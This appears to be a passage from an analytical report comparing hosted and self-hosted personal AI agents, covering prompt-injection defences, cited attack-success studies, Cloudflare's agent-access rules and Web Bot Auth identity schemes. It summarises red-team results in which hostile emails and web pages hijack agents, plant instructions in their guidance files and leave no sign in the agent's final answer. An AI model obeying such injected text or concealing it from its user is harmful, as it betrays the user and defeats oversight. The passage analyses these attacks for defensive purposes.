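User confirmation is part of the software layer. The agent asks before it pays or sends something. This works well for a few important actions, but Maria would soon tire of approving every click. She also can't rely on the agent's account of what it did. In the competition that Dziemian and colleagues describe, an attack usually counted only if the agent's final answer gave no sign of it, and thousands of attacks met that condition. The full record of an agent's actions would often reveal the attack, but few users will read it. A large host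 can afford a second program to check routine actions, though OpenClaw's developers are working on one too.

A more ambitious approach prevents untrusted text from determining the agent's actions. Kurakin and colleagues mention two such designs, CaMeL and FIDES. In CaMeL, one model writes a plan using only the user's request. A second model, which cannot use tools, reads the untrusted text and extracts the facts the plan needs. Ordinary software then carries out the plan and checks where each piece of data came from before letting a tool use it.

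For Maria's errand, the plan might be to read the invitation, extract the city and time, check the calendar and buy a ticket. A hostile invitation could supply the wrong city, but it couldn't add a step that forwards her mail. The design is less suitable for open-ended requests such as "deal with whatever my boss asks for in this email", because the email is supposed to determine what the agent does. Both designs are published, so a small software project could adopt them just as well as a large host could.

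Reflection, the company behind Beam, runs its agents with software that includes a short instruction to treat everything a tool returns as data and follow only the user's request. In one test in the *Beam Model Technical Report*, this instruction reduced the success rate of the fixed attack from 43.4% to 1.1% for Inkling 1T, the most vulnerable model, with no loss in performance on ordinary tasks. An adaptive attacker would probably succeed more often. The instruction is public, though, and adding it takes almost no effort.

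### Comparing hosted and self-hosted agents

No published study appears to have tested the same model in both a company's hosted agent and a self-hosted one. The closest, *AutoRedClaw* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026), ran four models in up to seven agent programs. Part of the study tested whether hostile emails and web pages could plant instructions in the files that guide an agent's later behaviour. The table shows the results for the two models that the study ran in an AI company's own program.

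| Model | Agent program | Successful attacks | Completed user tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | OpenClaw | 62.0% | 76.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Code (Anthropic) | 26.7% | 56.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | ZeroClaw | 18.7% | 75.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | SeClaw | 6.0% | 50.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | OpenClaw | 64.7% | 76.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | Codex (OpenAI) | 65.0% | 61.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | ZeroClaw | 11.3% | 57.3% |
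| GPT-5.4 | SeClaw | 9.3% | 39.3% |

ZeroClaw and SeClaw are designed for security. With Claude, ZeroClaw completed almost as many tasks as OpenClaw, and less than a third as many attacks succeeded. With GPT-5.4, the extra security came with a larger drop in completed tasks. The comparison is somewhat unfair to OpenClaw, because the researchers selected test cases through trial attacks on it.

The team ran every program in its own isolated containers, so the results reflect how the software works without the live monitoring or pooled reports a host might add. They show that the choice of program can matter a great deal even with the same model, and that software from a large company isn't necessarily safer. A fair test of hosting would run the same attacks against a company-hosted agent and a well-configured self-hosted agent that calls the same model.

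### When one attack works on everyone

Agents on a large host usually run the same software, with the same filters and similar settings, so someone who finds a way past the defences can try it on every user. An attacker can also open an account and practise on an ordinary copy of the agent, whereas the details of Maria's own setup are harder to discover. An attack that could reach ten million people also justifies much more effort than one that could reach a thousand.

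Suppose a host has ten million users. Each year there is a 1% chance that an attacker finds a method that works on all of them, at a cost of 100 dollars per user. The expected loss is

0.01 × 10,000,000 × $100 = $10 million a year.

Now suppose the same people are spread over 10,000 differently configured hosts with 1,000 users each, and each host independently has the same 1% chance of a successful attack. On average, attackers break 100 hosts a year and harm 100,000 users, so the expected loss is again $10 million. But the small hosts together lose between about $7 million and $13 million in nearly every year, while the large host loses nothing in 99 years out of 100, on average, and $1 billion in the other.

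If better defences cut the large host's yearly risk to 0.1%, its expected loss falls to $1 million. The large host is then much safer on average than the small hosts, but its worst case is still a $1 billion loss.

Small hosts would not fail independently, because many would run OpenClaw and call the same few models. Different companies' models also share weaknesses. Dziemian and colleagues found attack strategies that worked in 21 of their 41 scenarios and against several families of models. If failures were independent, the standard deviation of the small hosts' yearly loss, a measure of how much it varies, would be about $1 million. With a correlation of 0.1 between any two hosts' failures, it would be about $31 million. Ten thousand hosts that all depend on one model could have a worst case nearly as bad as the large host's.

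A large host can also reduce its worst-case loss. If it detects an attack after 10,000 users have been affected and blocks it for everyone else, the loss is $1 million instead of $1 billion. It would have to detect the attack quickly, since an attacker can send the same email to millions of people within hours, and it couldn't rely on complaints, since victims may not notice anything wrong. It could also release software changes to a small group of users first, or run different models for different groups so that the same attack is less likely to work on everyone.

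In the example with equal risks, Maria has a 1% chance each year of being successfully attacked, whichever kind of host she uses. If she cares only about her own safety, she has no reason to prefer a small host, and she should choose the large one if it is even slightly safer. The difference between the hosts' worst cases matters more to the banks and mail providers that would have to deal with millions of hijacked accounts at once. Fear of prompt injection could therefore lead people to large hosts even if spreading users across many small hosts would be safer for everyone else.

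## Cloudflare's rules for personal agents

Cloudflare runs a network that sits between websites and their visitors. When Maria's agent opens a site that uses Cloudflare, the request reaches one of Cloudflare's machines first. That machine can pass the request on, refuse it, or answer with a challenge, such as a box to tick. More than 20% of web domains are behind the network, according to Cloudflare (2026). The number of domains is a poor measure of traffic, as the email studies showed, but Cloudflare (2026) was serving 7.6 billion challenges a day in February.

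Site owners choose how strictly to treat automated visitors, but they rely on Cloudflare to detect and categorize them, so an owner who blocks "agents" blocks whatever Cloudflare has put in that category. Cloudflare's *The Internet has a second audience* (2026) reports that more than half the traffic to sites on the network is automated and AI agents are the fastest-growing part of it.

### From verified bots to personal agents

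Cloudflare's older programme is for verified bots, automated visitors whose owners are open about who they are and what they do. A typical example is a search engine's crawler, which does the repetitive job of indexing pages for the company that runs it. A personal agent does whatever its user asks, so vetting the company behind it isn't enough to predict how it will behave.

In August 2025 Cloudflare added a category called signed agents. Lee's *The age of agents* gives three conditions. An end user must generally direct the agent. The remote browser or other infrastructure it uses must sign the agent's requests with Web Bot Auth, a standard still being developed that lets automated visitors prove their identity cryptographically. The agent must comply with Cloudflare's policy. The first members were OpenAI's ChatGPT agent, the open-source agent Goose, and two companies that rent out remote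 browsers, Browserbase and Anchor Browser. Cloudflare's own remote browser, Browser Rendering, joined the same day.

Browserbase provides a signature for its browser no matter who runs the software that controls it. OpenClaw can use a Browserbase browser, so a self-hosted agent should be able to present a signature that Cloudflare recognises. Browserbase concedes that the usefulness of such an identity depends on how many partners accept it.

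On July 1, 2026, Cloudflare's *Your site, your rules* announced separate controls for search, agent and training traffic. Search crawlers index pages to answer questions later, training crawlers collect material to train models, and agents act for a person in real time. Site owners, including those on the free plan, can allow each category, block it everywhere, or block it only on pages with ads. According to Cloudflare's *Block AI Bots*, a block covers the verified bots in a category and some unverified ones.

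Since September 15, Cloudflare has by default blocked agents and training crawlers from pages with ads on new domains. It reasons that an ad shows the owner wants a person to see the page. *Permission Manifests for Web Agents* (2026) makes a similar distinction between sites that depend on human attention, which may not want even well-behaved agents, and shops and booking services, which have more to gain from them. The new default would not block Maria's agent from a railway's booking pages if they carry no ads, but a newspaper might block the same agent from a restaurant review.

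Verified status also became less valuable. Cloudflare used to allow all verified bots by default, but now a verified bot gets in only if the site allows its category. Cloudflare still blocks unverified bots by default. Suganthan concludes in *Cloudflare just changed the AI crawler defaults* that the web is becoming less open to AI agents by default. That seems right for new sites that show ads, though owners can change the setting.

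On November 4, 2026, Cloudflare introduced controls for individual personal agents (*See the agents, set the terms*, 2026). Site owners can now set a separate rule for each leading agent, and can choose to block some of them only on pages with ads (Cloudflare, *Changelog*). An agent popular enough to have its own setting is therefore easy to allow or block, and a shop could admit one company's agent while refusing a competitor's.

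### Who pays when the site cannot see the customer

The next day Cloudflare published *Agents aren’t humans (but they kinda are)* (2026), a position paper by Bryan Becker, a co-author of the July announcement. The paper is about agents that control a browser or computer in the cloud, and its two examples are Muse and Dots.

*Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues* (Rijo, 2026) sets out Becker's reasoning. When Maria visits the railway's site herself, the railway can see her device, her network address and how she behaves. When a hosted agent visits for her, the railway sees the agent's machine instead. Tools for preventing fraud, recognising loyal customers and earning money from ads all assume that the customer visits in person. If someone then disputes an order, abuses a password or has an agent read an article without anyone seeing the ads, the site bears the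 loss. Becker lists 14 such problems and finds that nearly all fall on websites. Websites are Cloudflare's customers, so Becker's count is not neutral, but the basic point about what a site can see is sound.

Proxies and VPNs, which relay a person's traffic through another machine, have long caused the same problem. A site could block them and ask the visitor to switch them off. Becker argues that this will stop working once most traffic comes from agents, because the site would be turning away most of its visitors. The paper doesn't estimate current agent traffic or when agents might outnumber people. Cloudflare's figure of more than half is not an estimate of agent traffic, since it includes crawlers and every other kind of automation.

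Becker's answer is the Intermediation Principle: the business relationship between users and sites, and everyone's security responsibilities, "must be upheld regardless of intermediation". Under this principle, the railway should be able to recognise Maria, serve her and hold her responsible when she acts through an agent, just as if she had come herself. It should also be able to recognise the agent and the company that runs it, because an agent can work around the clock and do many things at once.

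This puts a duty on the host that an ordinary browser company doesn't have. Meta could meet it fairly easily, since it knows its users and can expel them. Maria is both the user and the host of her own agent, so in a sense she could meet it too, but the railway has no particular reason to believe that she does.

Becker also sets out a four-level scale of user identity. A graded scale makes sense because a railway can show Maria's agent a timetable without knowing anything about her, but should know which account the agent acts for before refunding a ticket. Flanagan (2026), a specialist in digital identity, writes in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* that a site can establish that an agent has permission to do something without learning who gave the permission. Flanagan suggests that in some cases the site may not need to identify the agent at all.

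Cloudflare announced a Trusted Agent Delegation coalition to develop common rules and take the work to standards bodies, including the Internet Engineering Task Force. It did not name the members. If they are large agent companies and bot-defence companies, they might well write rules that suit large hosts, even without intending to exclude small ones.

### Blocking one account instead of a whole host

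Cloudflare warns that a site that blocks an abusive source may block everyone on the same agent platform, including honest people who only want to order a pizza. Agents on a large host share this risk, as do customers who send mail from one address.

Cloudflare's current remedy is the Hashed User ID. When Maria signs in to the railway's site, Cloudflare turns her username or other main login detail into a string of characters that doesn't reveal the original. According to Cloudflare's *Account Abuse Protection (Early Access)*, the string is unique to that site, so the railway cannot use it to find her account at a hotel. Cloudflare can also show the railway which recognised AI assistant made a login request and for which account, so the railway can write a rule that blocks one account.

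Suppose 100,000 of the railway's customers use the same hosted agent and 100 of them pay with stolen cards. The railway could stop the fraud by blocking the agent, but it would also turn away 99,900 honest customers, whereas blocking only the 100 accounts would stop the same fraud without affecting anyone else. Blocking by account largely removes the large host's biggest disadvantage, which is that all its users can be blocked because of a few.

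In practice the remedy is less complete:

- The railway learns which accounts are fraudulent only after some fraud has happened, and a fraudster can open a new one. The same Cloudflare product flags sign-ups from throwaway email addresses, which makes this harder but not impossible.
- The record of assistants covers only logins and sign-ups. An agent that reads pages without an account, or buys as a guest, leaves no such record.
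- User IDs are optional and available only to large customers with Cloudflare's Enterprise bot service. A small shop is more likely to judge the agent as a whole.

Cloudflare's rules are useful but less new than the name suggests, because any site with accounts could already suspend a bad customer. With Cloudflare, a site can also block that customer's requests before they reach its own servers, and can see whether an agent made the login.

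The identifier comes from Maria's account at the railway, not her host, so it would work just as well if she ran the agent herself. A site that judged every visitor by account would have little need for the host's reputation, which would undermine the second step of the argument for concentration. Mail servers can rarely do this, because the sender of a message usually has no account with the receiver. But a site-wide bot check may stop an agent before it reaches the login page, where its user's account could help.

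A per-site identifier also protects privacy better than a universal one would. Flanagan worries mainly that information exchanged to establish trust in an agent could let different services link one person's activities. An agent's requests can reveal more than ordinary browsing. For example, someone might ask an agent to find a flight that suits a medical condition and gets them to a job interview without their employer knowing. The Hashed User ID avoids linking accounts between sites, but any shared scheme for proving who an agent works for would also have to avoid linking them.

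### Why a home address may help an agent

Becker's main argument covers only agents that don't run on the user's own device. The paper discusses local agents separately, near the end, with OpenClaw as an example. The two cases differ because, if the agent runs on Maria's laptop, no remote machine comes between her and the railway, which still sees her own device and connection.

However, OpenClaw doesn't always run at home. If Maria runs it on a rented server, the railway sees a remote machine, even though she still controls it. OpenClaw then has the disadvantages of an intermediary but no well-known company to vouch for it.

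Home IP addresses are normal for website visitors, although mail receivers distrust them. Most customers browse from homes, offices and phones, so a request from a data centre is unusual.

Many web defences test whether a visitor is human, according to *Why web authentication breaks for AI agents* by Gradient, a venture capital firm that has invested in companies building browser agents. One test checks for "impossible travel", such as a login from Paris followed minutes later by one from Virginia. Others check typing rhythm, mouse movements and whether an account keeps using the same device. An agent in the cloud can fail several of these tests while doing exactly what its user asked. *reCAPTCHA and Web Bots Agents* (2025), Google's presentation about its own bot-detection service, calls agents "guilty by association" with abusive automation and concludes that they will need special treatment.

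An agent in Maria's usual browser passes some of these tests automatically because it has her address, her device and perhaps a login from last week. In *Know Your Agent*, Loosemore (2026) warns public services and businesses that software acting for a customer may look to them like an ordinary logged-in customer. Cloudflare acknowledges in its changelog that requests from assistants it doesn't recognise appear as ordinary traffic in its record of logins.

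Running an agent locally makes it harder to spot, but that advantage is not secure. It also doesn't exempt the agent from a site's rules, since Cloudflare's Agent category includes Claude or Gemini driving a person's own Chrome browser. Precursor, one of Cloudflare's newer products, puts a small program in the page to track a visitor's behavior throughout a session. Cloudflare also offers business customers a service that detects headless browsers, which run without a visible window and are common in automation. An agent that fills in a long form in half a second may be detected whatever its IP address.

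The proxy study found that spammers already relay mail through home connections. If fraudsters relayed agent traffic this way on a large scale, websites would have to trust home addresses less, and both Maria and her agent would probably face more challenges.

### One ticket by three routes

Suppose the railway uses Cloudflare, challenges or blocks bots it doesn't know, and allows recognised personal agents. Maria wants the same ticket to Lyon in each case.

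With a hosted agent, the request comes from the host's cloud. If Cloudflare recognises the agent, the railway's rule lets it in. The agent signs in to Maria's account and buys the ticket, and the railway may be able to see that an assistant logged in. If the payment later proves fraudulent, the railway can block the account and continue to serve the host's other users.

If Maria runs OpenClaw on a rented server, the request comes from a hosting company's address and carries no signature. Cloudflare is likely to identify it as automated, and the railway then blocks it or presents a challenge. OpenClaw leaves challenges for Maria to solve herself, so she may have to use her phone during a meeting. She could avoid this by renting a browser from a company on the signed-agent list while keeping OpenClaw on her own server.

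If she runs OpenClaw in her home browser, the railway sees a familiar customer on a familiar device. The purchase will probably go through unless the agent's behaviour looks mechanical, in which case it counts as another unverified bot.

The result depends on the railway's policy. The table gives the likely outcomes, inferred from Cloudflare's published rules. No one appears to have published a test of the same purchase by all three routes.

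| The railway's policy | Recognised hosted agent | OpenClaw on a rented server | OpenClaw in a home browser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow known agents and challenge unknown bots | Gets in | Probably meets a challenge | Probably gets in |
| Block agents on pages with ads | Fails on those pages | Probably fails there too | Probably gets in |
| Block one named hosted agent | Fails if it is the one named | May still meet a challenge | Probably gets in |
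| Block all agents | Fails | Probably fails | Gets in unless Cloudflare detects it |

Cloudflare's rules are hardest on agents that run on rented servers, and scans found many of the exposed OpenClaw installations in commercial clouds. Their owners could solve much of the problem without switching to Muse or Dots, by running the browser at home or renting a recognised one.

Payment could give recognised agents a further advantage. *Securing agentic commerce* (Lohe and Allen) describes schemes from Visa and Mastercard that use Web Bot Auth to help merchants tell approved shopping agents from malicious bots. PPC Land's *Cloudflare partners with Visa and Mastercard to secure AI agent shopping* explains that merchants may want to block most automation without losing sales from authorised agents. If shops required such approval at the checkout, a home IP address would no longer be enough for an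 agent to buy from them.

### Cloudflare as gatekeeper

Critics object that one company decides which agents count as trustworthy. An essay summarised in FeedBagel's *Cloudflare's Signed Agents System Criticized as Internet Gatekeeping* calls an allowlist run by one company "vendor approval not an internet protocol". Agent Community's *Web Bot Auth, not for agents* welcomes the signatures but criticises the programme built on them as centralised and curated. To become a verified bot or signed agent, an applicant must meet Cloudflare's policy and reach a minimum volume of traffic. Cloudflare removes inactive entries and restores them when their traffic returns. One household's agent is unlikely to send enough traffic to qualify, much as Maria's mail server sends too few messages a week to build a reputation.

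Cloudflare replies that websites decide which bots to allow. Its *Building an open Agentic Internet* describes Web Bot Auth as a way for a bot to identify itself to any site, so that publishers can make that choice. The standard is open, and a site or a competing security company can check signatures without Cloudflare's help. Cloudflare also writes that "there are wanted bots and there are unwanted humans," rejecting the idea that automation is bad in itself.

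This reply is correct about who makes the final decision, but it understates the list's influence. Many owners will presumably keep the default settings, and even those who change them rely on Cloudflare's judgement about how to classify visitors. Cloudflare openly acknowledges this power in its July announcement, which describes the loss of trusted status across its customers' domains as "a deterrent with teeth". Operators of mail blocklists have similar power over senders.

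Cloudflare has made the process of joining more transparent. Applicants used to fill in a form and could wait indefinitely for an answer. According to PPC Land's *Cloudflare bot submissions grow 7 times since 2023 as review turns automatic* (2026), they have been able to track a submission and see the reasons for a decision since August 28, 2026, and Cloudflare now receives about seven times as many submissions a year as in 2023. Faster and clearer decisions help a small company that builds agents, but not a person whose single agent is too small to qualify.

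Cloudflare concedes in its July announcement that its system of trust may not extend beyond "the users who can afford to be identifiable", and that small sources of traffic need privacy. sysdesign-wiki's *Cloudflare — Moving past bots vs. humans* (2026) summarises the difficulty as a trade-off in which a system for limiting traffic can have at most two of decentralisation, anonymity and accountability. A list of known hosts gives up some decentralisation to get accountability. Cloudflare is also working on anonymous credentials, which would let a site limit or block a visitor without learning who it is. These could serve a self-hosted agent much better than a list of large companies does, if sites accepted them from many issuers.

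Cloudflare has a commercial interest on both sides, because it sells protection from bots to websites and sells remote browsers and computing power to people who build bots. In January 2026 it released Moltworker, which runs OpenClaw on Cloudflare's platform. Cloudflare's *Browser Run* describes this as a way to "self-host" an assistant without new hardware. The user would still control the software, but it would run on Cloudflare's machines. On August 4 the company announced wallets that agents can use to pay for access (Manic, 2026, *Cloudflare Gives AI Agents Wallets That Pay For What They Access*). The user identifiers are part of an anti-fraud product that Cloudflare is offering free only for a limited period.

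Demand for several of these products would increase if agents needed recognition to use the web. That doesn't show that Cloudflare gives its own products easier access, and it assigns its Browser Rendering product a bot score of 1, the score for traffic that is certainly automated, and does not accept it as a verified bot. Acceptance rates for large and small applicants, and for agents that do and don't use Cloudflare's services, would be better evidence of whether it favors some over others, but Cloudflare doesn't appear to have published any.

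## Web Bot Auth: can a small host prove who it is?

A small host can prove, without anyone's permission, that it holds a particular cryptographic key. Web Bot Auth, the draft standard behind Cloudflare's signed agents, works the same way for a home laptop as for Meta's cloud. A website that checks the signature can recognise an agent it has dealt with before. The website still decides separately whether to let the agent in, and small hosts are likely to have more trouble with that step.

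### How an agent signs a request

*HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) sets out the main specification. Meunier works at Cloudflare and Major at Google. Suppose Maria owns the domain maria.example and runs her agent at home with software that supports the standard. When the agent looks up trains to Lyon, the exchange goes as follows.

1. Maria's software has already created a pair of keys. The private key stays on her machine. The public key is in a small file, called a key directory, at a fixed address on her website.
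2. The software uses the private key to sign parts of the agent's request. It must sign either the name of the railway's site or the full address of the page, along with the address of the key directory. It also includes the times when the signature begins and expires.
3. The agent sends the request with three extra lines, which contain the signature, a list of what it covers and the address of the directory.
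4. The railway, or Cloudflare on its behalf, fetches the directory, finds the right key and checks the signature. It keeps a copy of the directory for later requests.
5. If the signature is valid, the railway can allow, limit or block the directory's address, much as it would an IP address.

If the railway cannot fetch the directory, it should treat the request as unverified rather than as having a bad signature, and keep any copy of the directory it already has. Maria's website could then go down for an evening without the railway treating her agent's requests as forged.

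A valid signature proves that the signer holds a key published at that address. It doesn't show who runs the agent, whether the agent behaves well or whether Maria authorised the purchase. A fraudster can set up a directory as easily as Maria can, and move to a new address after a site blocks the old one. DKIM has the same limit. Meunier and Major accept it in Web Bot Auth because they designed the protocol for honest agents that want sites to recognise them.

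Someone who obtains a signed request may also be able to reuse its signature. A signature that covers only the site's name works for any page on that site until it expires, and the recommended maximum lifetime is 24 hours. Signing the page address too and choosing a short lifetime reduce this risk.

Signatures can help small hosts in particular. *Use Cases for Authentication of Web Bots* (Nottingham, 2026) points out that an agent on rented machines loses its reputation whenever its IP address changes. With a signature, it can keep the same identity. Maria's agent could also sign requests it sends through a rented browser, and the browser company would add its own signature. The railway could then tell her agent apart from the company's other customers.

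But a signature also makes Maria easy to track. Her agent gives every site it visits the same name, maria.example, which only her household uses, whereas millions of people may share a large host's key. Meunier and Major warn that tying a key to one person exposes that person to tracking and profiling.

### Progress and doubts at the IETF

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the internet's main standards body, took up the idea in July 2025. At the first session, 120 people thought the IETF was the right place for the work and one disagreed, according to the minutes (IETF, 2025). The working group's charter was approved on October 23, 2025, with specifications due in April 2026 (IETF, *Web Bot Auth (webbotauth)*).

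The group missed that deadline. According to the revision history in IETF's *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (2026), the group adopted Meunier and Major's document only on September 1, 2026. The document is a working draft that the group can still change.

Part of the delay came from disagreement about the purpose of the work. In November 2025, several participants asked the group to define the problem before discussing solutions, and the chairs dropped the detailed presentations they had planned. According to the minutes from the IETF (2025), Daniel Gillmor argued that if the cat-and-mouse game between sites and bots continues with or without Web Bot Auth, the standard's overall effect would seem to be "a fast lane for well-resourced providers". John Levine compared the problem to spam and noted that email reputation systems were still imperfect after three decades of development.

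Nottingham explains how such a fast lane could lead to concentration. Once sites can check signatures, they may require them from every bot, which would make it harder for new bots to get started and help established ones in some markets. EFF (2026), a digital rights group, fears that sites will admit only bots on an approved list and charge for a place on it, which would shut out researchers, archivists and startups.

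Both worries are mainly about what sites do with signatures. Sites can already keep lists of approved IP addresses, but signatures would make such lists more accurate and easier to maintain. In *Web Bot Auth*, slides for the first session, Nottingham distinguished choke points over access, which the web already has, from choke points over identity, which would be new. The current draft mostly avoids choke points over identity, since anyone who controls a web address can publish a key there, but it cannot stop sites from admitting only agents they have heard of.

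Under its charter, the group is to avoid "architectural bottlenecks" and address the effects on the openness of the web. It is less clear how much the group will do for agents at home. David Schinazi, one of the chairs, said during the first session that an agent on a laptop was outside the scope of the initial charter. The version the IETF approved covers AI agents that act for end users and doesn't mention laptops.

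### Three places to keep the key

*Hosted Key Directories for Web Bot Auth* (Singh 2026), a proposal to the working group, is about people like Maria, who may have no website on which to publish a key. Singh compares three arrangements and favours the hosted directory. Singh also develops and runs software for hosted directories, and so has an interest in that choice.

Maria can publish the key in her own directory at maria.example. Singh rates the work as high, which is fair for someone who has never owned a domain, but adding a small file to an existing website takes little work. Meunier and Major also let an agent point to a key file at any secure web address, so she might be able to use a page on somebody else's site. With her own directory, she keeps the same identity if she moves the agent from her laptop to a rented server, and no stranger can damage that identity.

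If someone steals Maria's private key, she can remove the matching public key from the directory. Sites will still accept requests signed with the stolen key until their saved copies of the directory expire, and the protocol has no faster way to cancel a key. In Meunier and Major's example, a copy lasts one day, long enough for a thief sending one request per second to make 86,400 requests. Maria can choose a shorter period.

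**A key held by a platform.** Maria rents a browser or a whole agent from a company that signs everything its customers send. She has nothing to set up, but the identity belongs to the company. If she leaves, she loses it and any access that sites had granted to it. Sites that judge the company as a whole will also hold its other customers' abuse against her. The company can presumably stop signing for a bad customer at once, but a theft of its key would affect every customer.

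**A hosted directory.** A company, called a registry, publishes Maria's public key, while the private key stays on her machine. This takes her little work, and she can move the agent wherever she likes. The registry could publish a false key under her name, but it could not sign with her real one. Singh's software sets a 300-second limit on how long sites should keep a copy of the directory, so a thief who had her private key and sent one request per second could make at most 300 requests after she removed the public key.

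Whether a registry's customers get blocked together depends on how it arranges their addresses. Singh reports that at least one widely used verification programme treats all the keys in a directory as a single agent. If a thousand customers share a directory, one spammer could get them all blocked. Singh therefore recommends giving each customer a separate address, such as maria.agents.registry.example. A site could still block everything under registry.example, just as some mail servers block a hosting company's whole address range.

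The hosted directory is also less portable than it appears. Under Meunier and Major's rules, an agent's identity is the address of its directory, not its key. If Maria changes registry, her address changes too, and sites have no reason to connect the new address with her old record. She could keep her address if the registry let her use her own domain, but then she would need a domain again.

| | Own directory | Key held by a platform | Hosted directory |
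|---|---|---|---|
| Cost to Maria | A web address and some setup | No setup, but she pays for the platform | Registration and any fee |
| Identity survives a move of the agent | Yes | No | Yes, if she stays with the registry |
| Harm from other users' abuse | Very little | Potentially high | Low with separate addresses, high with a shared one |
| Time for sites to reject a stolen key | Up to a day in the draft's example | Depends on the platform | Up to 5 minutes with Singh's software |

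Hosted directories could well concentrate too. Singh compares them to DKIM, where most domains publish their keys through a handful of mail providers. But a directory doesn't run anyone's agent, so a few large directories would have much less power than a few large hosts.

A more immediate problem is that software in use doesn't always match the draft. Singh found in July 2026 that at least one major verifier accepted only the old format for the directory's address, although Meunier and Major require agents to send the new one. A large company can test its agent against each important verifier, but Maria would probably just see her requests fail.

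### Vetting an agent without naming it

In *Anonymous Bot Authentication*, Rescorla and Barnes (2026) propose avoiding the tracking problem with anonymous credentials, which prove that somebody vetted the holder without revealing who the holder is. Their draft is at an early stage and has had little security analysis, but the IETF (2026) scheduled 40 minutes for it at the working group's July meeting, as much time as for Meunier and Major's draft.

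Maria first registers with an anchor, an organisation that vets agents against a published policy. One anchor might require a registered company or a domain name, while another might charge $100. If she qualifies, the anchor gives her agent a signed endorsement.

When the agent first visits the railway's site, it sends a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that it has a valid endorsement without revealing anything else. The railway learns that the anchor vetted the visitor, but it cannot find out who the visitor is, even by comparing records with the anchor. The proof also contains a code tied to the site and the current period. If the agent tries to register twice in the same period, the code will be the same, so the railway can refuse the second registration. The code is different at another site, so the two sites cannot use it to connect her visits.

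The railway then issues a credential with a limit, perhaps 100 requests a day. Cloudflare's *Anonymous credentials* (2025) describes one suitable type, which contains a counter. Each time the agent uses the credential, the site replaces it with one whose counter is lower. The cryptography lets the site check that requests remain without seeing the exact number, which it could otherwise use to recognise the agent.

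The table compares this system with an ordinary Web Bot Auth signature.

| What the site or user wants | Signature | Anonymous credential |
|---|---|---|
| Limit the number of requests from one agent | Yes | Yes |
| Admit only agents that meet a condition, such as payment | Only with other information about the agent | Yes, if an anchor checks it |
| Allow or block a named agent | Yes | No |
| Review what one agent has done | Yes | No |
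| Build a reputation for one agent | Yes | No |
| Prevent sites from linking the agent's visits | No | Yes, unless its IP address or browser gives it away |

A site may still be able to stop an abusive visitor without knowing who it is. With the counter system, it could refuse to issue a misbehaving visitor's next credential, which should keep that visitor out until the next period. But it could not decide in advance to exclude a particular competitor's agent or a particular researcher. EFF would presumably consider that an advantage.

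The limits work only if endorsements are hard to collect. Suppose an endorsement costs $1 and allows 100 requests a day at each site. A spammer would need 1,000 endorsements to make 100,000 requests a day at one site, which would cost $1,000. At $100 each, they would cost $100,000, but Maria would also have to pay $100 before her agent could look up a train. An anchor could check identity documents instead of charging a high price, but it would then hold sensitive records about its users.

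### Why a few anchors may dominate

Agents and sites both benefit from having few anchors. Maria wants one or two endorsements that work almost everywhere. If each site accepted different anchors, sites would keep asking her agent to register with a new one, which Rescorla and Barnes call the least desirable outcome. Site owners have little time to study hundreds of vetting policies. Large anchors also protect privacy better, because an endorsement from an anchor with five customers reveals a lot about whoever uses it.

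These anchors could charge more or refuse someone, and a person refused by every major anchor might lose access to much of the web. They would still have less power than a host, because an anchor cannot see which sites the agent visits or change what the agent does. Maria could also change anchors without moving her agent.

Small anchors might survive if several of them agreed to follow the same policy. An agent could then prove that one of the group had endorsed it, without revealing which one. Customers of a small anchor would have the same anonymity as customers of a large one, and sites could not favour the large one. Each anchor in the group would also have a reason to watch the others, since lax vetting by one would hurt them all.

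Cloudflare's 2025 design favours large hosts more. The company that runs an AI platform vouches for its users. When a user logs in, the platform lets them collect a limited number of tokens from an issuer, such as 100 an hour. If the platform lets people collect too many, the issuer may stop trusting it. This suits Muse or Dots, whose makers know their users, but no company vouches for Maria's home agent. The company whose model she calls could perhaps do so, because it has her account and payment details. She would then depend on that company for access to websites as well as for the model.

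A site also needs the issuer's secret key to check the credentials Cloudflare describes, so a credential issued by Cloudflare works only at sites behind Cloudflare. Those sites make up a fifth of web domains, enough to make the credential valuable and put smaller issuers at a disadvantage. Cloudflare notes that versions anyone can check are possible but take more resources to run. For small hosts and small issuers, the extra resources seem worthwhile.

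Browser makers could become another source of credentials. *Keeping the internet authentic* (Collins, 2026) reports that Cloudflare and browser makers are working on a protocol to verify legitimate access by people and AI agents. If an agent in Maria's own browser could use the browser's credential, she would not need a large agent host, but she would need one of the few browsers that sites accept.

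### The precedent of web certificates

Web certificates are an encouraging precedent. A certificate lets a browser confirm that it has reached the real maria.example and set up an encrypted connection. Owners of small sites usually used to have to pay for a certificate and install it by hand. As browsers began to warn visitors about unencrypted sites, the expense and work could have given owners a reason to move to a large web host that handled certificates for them.

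Let's Encrypt, a non-profit issuer, removed most of that pressure by issuing free certificates automatically, starting in 2015. Software on Maria's server requests a certificate and puts a file at an agreed address to prove that she controls the domain. Let's Encrypt checks the file and issues the certificate within minutes. Maria doesn't have to move her server, and her private key never leaves it.

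Certificate issuing still became concentrated, and Let's Encrypt is now the largest issuer. Rescorla and Barnes use certificates as a model for anchors because millions of websites rely on a much smaller number of issuers. The concentration does site owners fairly little harm, because browsers accept certificates from any approved issuer. If Let's Encrypt refused Maria, she could get a certificate from another issuer and keep her domain, her server and her visitors.

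Free, automatic registration could do the same for agents' keys. A registry can check that Maria controls a key as easily as Let's Encrypt checks that she controls a domain. But certificates had two advantages that agents lack.

A certificate only has to show a browser that a server controls a domain, so a fraudulent shop can get one for its own domain as easily as an honest shop. But website operators want to know whether an agent will cause trouble, and no free automatic check can establish that.

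Browser makers also set common rules for issuers, so a certificate that works in one major browser nearly always works in the others. Websites don't have to accept the same agents or anchors. If Cloudflare and its main competitors agreed to accept any anchor that met a public standard, an agent's credential would work across websites much as a website's certificate works across browsers. Without such an agreement, a free credential from a small anchor might be of little use.

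### Sites that want a record of conduct

At the November 2025 meeting, Alissa Cooper called identity a poor proxy for reputation or good behaviour. Reyzelman (2026) similarly argues in *Intent, Not Identity* that a site can use the new identity systems to learn who a visitor is, but not whether to let it in. The IETF group has excluded reputation from its work, and Meunier and Major define no way for sites to share their assessments of an agent.

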